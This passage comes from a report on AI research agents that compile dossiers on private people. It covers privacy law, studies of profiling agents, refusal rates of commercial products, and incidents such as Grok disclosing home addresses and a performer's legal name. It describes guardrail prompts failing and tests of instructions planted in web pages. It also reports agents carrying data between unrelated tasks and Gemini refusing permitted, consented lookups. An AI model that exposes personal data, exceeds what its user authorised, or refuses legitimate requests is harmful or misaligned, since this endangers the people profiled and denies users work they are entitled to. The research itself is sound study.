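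In a slightly more relevant test, OpenAI gave dots a series of related tasks and checked whether they respected the limits of each. The share of samples with moderate violations rose from 8.6% with five tasks in between to 19.7% with ten. One example OpenAI gives of such a violation is carrying information between unrelated tasks, the kind of movement between settings that is a privacy concern under contextual integrity. But the test measured whether agents stay within what their users have authorised, so it doesn't show whether they would refuse a search that a stalker had authorised.

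### Reducing the supply of personal facts

OpenAI's safeguards do not apply to other developers' agents. Some products are less cautious than others, as the contrast between Grok and other chatbots showed, and someone who wants an address can try several, so the least cautious one matters most. Removing personal details from the web, or from the brokers that sell them, would protect people against every agent.

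California's Delete Act, passed in 2023, makes it easier for residents to have their data deleted by data brokers. A resident can send one deletion request to all registered brokers through a state website. Since August 2026, the Act has required brokers to check for new requests at least every 45 days and to keep deleting data they later acquire about the same person. Without continued deletion, a broker could buy the same record again the following month. But the law exempts some publicly available information, including certain government records, and people-search sites draw heavily on public records. It also does not cover a school newsletter, since a school is not a data broker.

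The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation covers more kinds of organisation. It gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances, such as when they withdraw the consent an organisation relied on. If Joan lived in the EU, she could ask her gym to take her name off its page. She would find it harder to get a newspaper to remove her name from her aunt's obituary, because the right does not apply where publication is necessary for freedom of expression and information.

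EU law also addresses aggregation more directly. In *Google Spain* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people can sometimes require a search engine to remove links from the results for their name, even if the original page is lawful and stays online. The court reasoned that these results bring together facts that would otherwise be hard to connect, and so give the searcher a profile of the person. This reasoning applies at least as strongly to a research agent, which also reads the pages and writes the profile. However, removing the links is only a partial remedy, because people can still reach the page by other routes.

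People also have to know that a page exists before they can ask for its removal. Joan may never have seen the newsletter or the obituary. A research agent could find them for her, but only if its developer lets people look up information about themselves.

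## Independent tests of agents that build profiles

OpenAI's scores measure how its own products respond to its own prompts. Researchers outside OpenAI have tested whether an agent can build an accurate profile of a person, whether commercial products will do so on request, and whether defences prevent it. Success on one of these tests is weak evidence about the others, because a model that refuses in its maker's app may comply inside an agent built by someone else, and a product that never refuses may return mostly errors.

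### Contact details and the models of 2024

In an early test, reported in *When LLMs Go Online*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash for the names, email addresses, phone numbers, office addresses and personal web pages of the computer science professors at ten leading universities. The models worked from memory, with a search tool, or with search and the ability to open pages and follow links.

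With all the tools, GPT-4o found 570 professors, along with email addresses for 95.9% of them, office addresses for 91.2% and phone numbers for 71.4%. Claude found 612 professors and did about as well on email addresses but worse on phone numbers (62.4%). From memory alone, Claude produced 1,384 names, of which only 795 were right.

These rates make the agents look better at compiling dossiers than they are. Kim and colleagues asked for each person's details five times and counted a success if any answer matched what was online, so a user who asked once would probably do worse. University departments also publish most of these details to help people get in touch, which makes the agents' output closer to a staff directory than a dossier.

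Gemini refused to collect the details with or without web tools, while GPT-4o and Claude complied. In separate tests of impersonation and phishing, GPT-4o and Claude refused less often when they had web access. Kim and colleagues found that the search-only version, which was less thorough, collected one person's details in about 9 seconds for 2 cents. The models were a year old when the team presented the work at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025.

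### Profiles of thirty computer scientists

*Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built specifically to profile people. The first study recruited 30 consenting researchers, each of whom was first author on a paper at a recent computer science conference. The agent started with each person's name and main affiliation. Annotators checked every fact by hand, about 8,000 of them for one tool.

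The agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, found about 96 facts per person, 93% of them correct. Three computer science PhD students, serving as the human experts, found about 15 per person, all correct. If the 96 includes the errors, a typical profile held about 89 true statements and 7 false ones, which the reader would have to tell apart.

A profile cost less than $3 and took about 21 minutes, slightly longer than the students' 18. The paper's abstract gives a shorter time, with over 90% accuracy "within 10 minutes", and other runs did meet that limit. With GPT-4o, for example, the agent took about 5 minutes and found 70 facts at 92% accuracy.

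The number of facts in a profile is a poor measure of how much it could hurt someone. The largest categories of facts the agent found were accomplishments, such as publications and awards, and links to people's own pages. A long list of papers can fill a profile without helping a stalker. The agent rarely found anything about health or finances, but it found current or past locations and personal relationships. Averaged over the four models tested, about 87% of the location facts and 94% of the relationship facts were correct.

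Accuracy also varied widely by kind of fact. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent was right 98% of the time on personality, values and beliefs, but only 59% of the time on name, age, sex and ethnicity. That was Gemini's worst category, though it looks like the easiest. With GPT-4.1, the agent was right only 21% of the time on personality, values and beliefs.

### Agents compared with human investigators

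Chen and colleagues conclude that their agent surpasses human experts, but Lin, Pi and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego found the reverse. *Consent-Based LLM-OSINT for Person Profile Compilation* describes their agent for open-source intelligence (OSINT), the practice of gathering information from public sources. The agent ran on Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download. In February 2026 they tested it on ten consenting people, giving it only each person's name to start with.

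| | Claims correct | Known facts found | Fields with contradictions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 81% | 73% | 18% | 1.5 hours |
| Agent without the clean-up stage | 67% | 70% | 42% | 2 hours |
| Human analyst | 95% | 93% | 0% | 4.2 hours |

The clean-up stage merges duplicate entries and settles conflicts between sources. It barely changed how much the agent found but made the result much more reliable, which suggests that a large part of the work is deciding which facts belong together.

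The comparison favours the analyst somewhat, because the answer key came from a manual search whose results the subjects then corrected. But the two studies' results probably differ mainly because of how long the humans worked. Chen's students spent 18 minutes on each person, while Lin's analyst had no time limit and worked until the profile seemed complete. Lin and colleagues also scored a fixed list of fields, so their agent got no credit for finding many minor facts. A patient investigator still seems to produce the better profile, but few people would spend four hours on each of a hundred strangers, and an agent could profile them all cheaply.

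### Volunteers who checked their own profiles

Academics have unusually full public records, so for their second study, Chen and colleagues recruited 30 volunteers of varied ages and occupations and asked them to check their own profiles. The agent, using GPT-4.1, found about 68 facts per person in 6 minutes, and the volunteers confirmed 92% of them.

The same model had found about 101 facts per computer scientist, at 79% accuracy. That is roughly 80 correct facts per computer scientist and 63 per volunteer, so the agent still found many facts about people outside the first group. However, people who guard their privacy closely may not have volunteered, and Lin and colleagues had trouble recruiting for that reason.

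In one case, the agent combined dated, non-sensitive posts about cafes and restaurants to work out a volunteer's weekly journey between two cities, the location of the family home and a likely income bracket. This is the same kind of harm as Joan's timetable, and here the volunteer confirmed the result and was shocked by it.

Some experiments also measured how useful personal information is to someone who wants to influence the person it describes. Chen's volunteers chose between job suggestions, products and post titles without knowing how the researchers had produced them. In 70% to 97% of comparisons, they preferred those based on the agent's profile to those based on less information. Kim and colleagues had models write phishing emails to 60 people, starting from their email addresses. For the most effective type of email, 28 of the 60 said in a survey that they would click the link,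 though people may behave differently with a real inbox.

### How people rate the intrusion

Chen and colleagues surveyed another 60 people about six situations in which a stranger looks someone up, including dating, online gaming and dealings with neighbours. Participants rated the intrusion from 1 to 7. They objected least to the stranger finding stated identifiers, more to inferences from a single source, and most to conclusions drawn by combining sources. The order was the same in all six situations, which supports Solove's view that aggregation is a harm of its own.

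The participants disagreed much more when asked directly whether systematic profiling from public data invades privacy, with answers ranging from "not an invasion" to "very severe invasion". Many people seem to accept strangers reading each page but object to what a stranger can conclude from all of them together.

They rated health and finances as the most sensitive categories, at 7.0 each, followed by location at 6.9 and contact details at 6.8. Accomplishments scored 3.1. The agent was therefore best at finding the information people considered least sensitive, with the important exception of location. The survey recruited participants through university mailing lists and academic networks, and most of them knew language models well, so their ratings may not match those of the general public.

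### What commercial products did when asked

Chen and colleagues also asked commercial products to profile the 30 computer scientists. The table compares the five deep research products they tested with GPT-4o's ordinary search and reasoning mode.

| Product | Requests refused | Facts per person | Facts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, deep research | 100% | none | none |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro, deep research | 0% | 7.4 | 57% |
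| Perplexity, deep research | 0% | 5.4 | 54% |
| Qwen3 Coder, deep research | 0% | 9.8 | 27% |
| Meta AI, deep research | 0% | 18.1 | 0.7% |
| GPT-4o, search and reasoning | 0% | 9.2 | 92% |

Most of the products that complied did the job badly. Meta AI gave the most facts, but fewer than 1% of them were correct. With only 30 requests per product, a product that refused none could still have a true refusal rate of up to about 11%.

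How often Gemini 2.5 Pro refused depended on the product it ran in. It refused every request in deep research mode and none in its search and reasoning mode. Inside the purpose-built agent, it refused for one person in 30. A refusal rate measured in one app is therefore weak evidence of how the same model will behave in another.

Chen and colleagues read the low refusal rates as a sign that commercial models lack a suitable guardrail, but this sample does not establish that. The subjects were published researchers, and a product that lists a researcher's papers, employer and university page may be doing what its developer intends. A product that supplied the papers but withheld the home address would also count as not refusing. Gemini's perfect score could itself be a fault, since Gemini would also turn away a conference organiser checking a speaker's background. The comparison does not break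 down which kinds of fact each product returned, so readers cannot tell a failed safeguard from a permitted answer.

In another test, Chen and colleagues took ten random usernames from each of 11 platforms with built-in AI features, most of them social media, and asked the platform's AI to profile each user. These were ordinary accounts, so the results can't be defended on the grounds that the subjects were scholars. Eight platforms answered directly, including X, TikTok and Microsoft, while Reddit and WeChat gave no profile. In the one response the researchers describe, the AI included partial phone numbers and details of daily routine. They reported the problem to the platforms that had produced profiles, and only the workplace app Feishu indicated that it planned to act.

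The product comparison did not include OpenAI's deep research, but Lin and colleagues tried both it and Claude, and report that both often refused to compile a profile. This is consistent with OpenAI's high scores but doesn't confirm them, because Lin and colleagues publish no counts. They mentioned in their requests that the subjects had consented, so some of the refusals blocked a use that the subject had agreed to.

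Requests for a home address are a clearer test, because a product almost certainly should decline them. Harrison Dupré reports in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* that Grok flatly declined only once in Futurism's test of 33 names. It often added unrequested phone numbers, email addresses and relatives' addresses, and in a dozen cases it gave details of the wrong people. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined similar requests. The refusals Sherman reported for EPIC are weaker evidence, because he asked for "someone's" address without giving a name, which is an easy request to refuse.

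### Attempts to stop the agent

Chen and colleagues found that guardrail prompts, which tell a model to refuse to profile private people, almost never stopped their purpose-built agent. The result does not cover controls outside the model, such as monitoring an account for repeated searches. A developer can also block such requests in its own product, as with Gemini's deep research.

People might instead try to protect themselves by adding text to their own pages that tells an agent to ignore its task or gives it false information. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) described the resistance of browsing models to planted instructions as largely unexplored. Chen and colleagues tried both kinds of text, separately and together, on four models. Neither kind ever worked on three of the models, and on the fourth the highest success rate was 0.23%,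 counting garbled output as a success. Even if such text worked, it would do nothing about pages that other people had written.

Removing the source pages seems more promising. Chen and colleagues helped some volunteers use their profiles to ask websites to erase pages, and the sites took down the originals and later copies. The paper does not give the number of requests or failures. It also reports that all the volunteers felt the information was beyond their control, so these successes may have been exceptions.

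Chen and colleagues suggest that publishers could also expose less personal information by stripping hidden data from files and using initials in award announcements where a full name is unnecessary. Of 49 images their agent collected, 7 still carried hidden data such as the camera model or location. Nobody has yet measured how much less an agent would find if publishers made these changes.

### Reported incidents

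All of these results come from tests. Reports of harm to people outside a study are fewer and harder to verify.

In the best-known case, from February 2026, Grok publicly gave an adult performer's legal name and birthdate when nobody had asked for them, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1443*. The performer had worked to keep both private. Impersonation accounts then reportedly appeared, along with stolen content reposted under the legal name. CyberScoop says Grok disclosed a legal name and address, and doesn't mention a birthdate. It quotes the performer as saying that other AI scrapers had since spread the information.

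The two accounts agree that Grok disclosed the legal name but differ on what else it disclosed. The database entry is based on a single news report and says only that the disclosure allegedly contributed to the harassment. Still, the incident is closer to ordinary doxxing than anything in the laboratory studies, because Grok published the details itself. It is weaker evidence about research agents, because nobody had asked for a dossier and neither account describes a long search across many sources.

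An entry in an incident list is not always evidence of a victim. OECD's *Grok AI Chatbot Exposes Sensitive Personal Data of Individuals* (2025) classifies Grok's disclosure of addresses as "a realized harm". The news reports it lists appeared around the time of Futurism's test and describe the same behaviour. The people named in that test lost some privacy, but a journalist testing whether a chatbot will reveal an address poses little danger to the person who lives there.

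Chen and colleagues also describe a complaint in China that an AI app had revealed a user's social media ID after the user deleted the post containing it. They analysed 2,159 comments on a separate post about universities publicising their students' names and photographs. Some commenters mentioned harassment and anxiety, but the researchers could not verify those experiences, and many commenters were discussing ordinary search tools.

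None of these reports shows someone using a research agent's dossier to stalk or attack a private individual, but that is only weak evidence that it has not happened. A stalker has no reason to publish the dossier or say how he got it, and his victim may not know it exists. The developer might have a record of the request, but outsiders cannot search those records.
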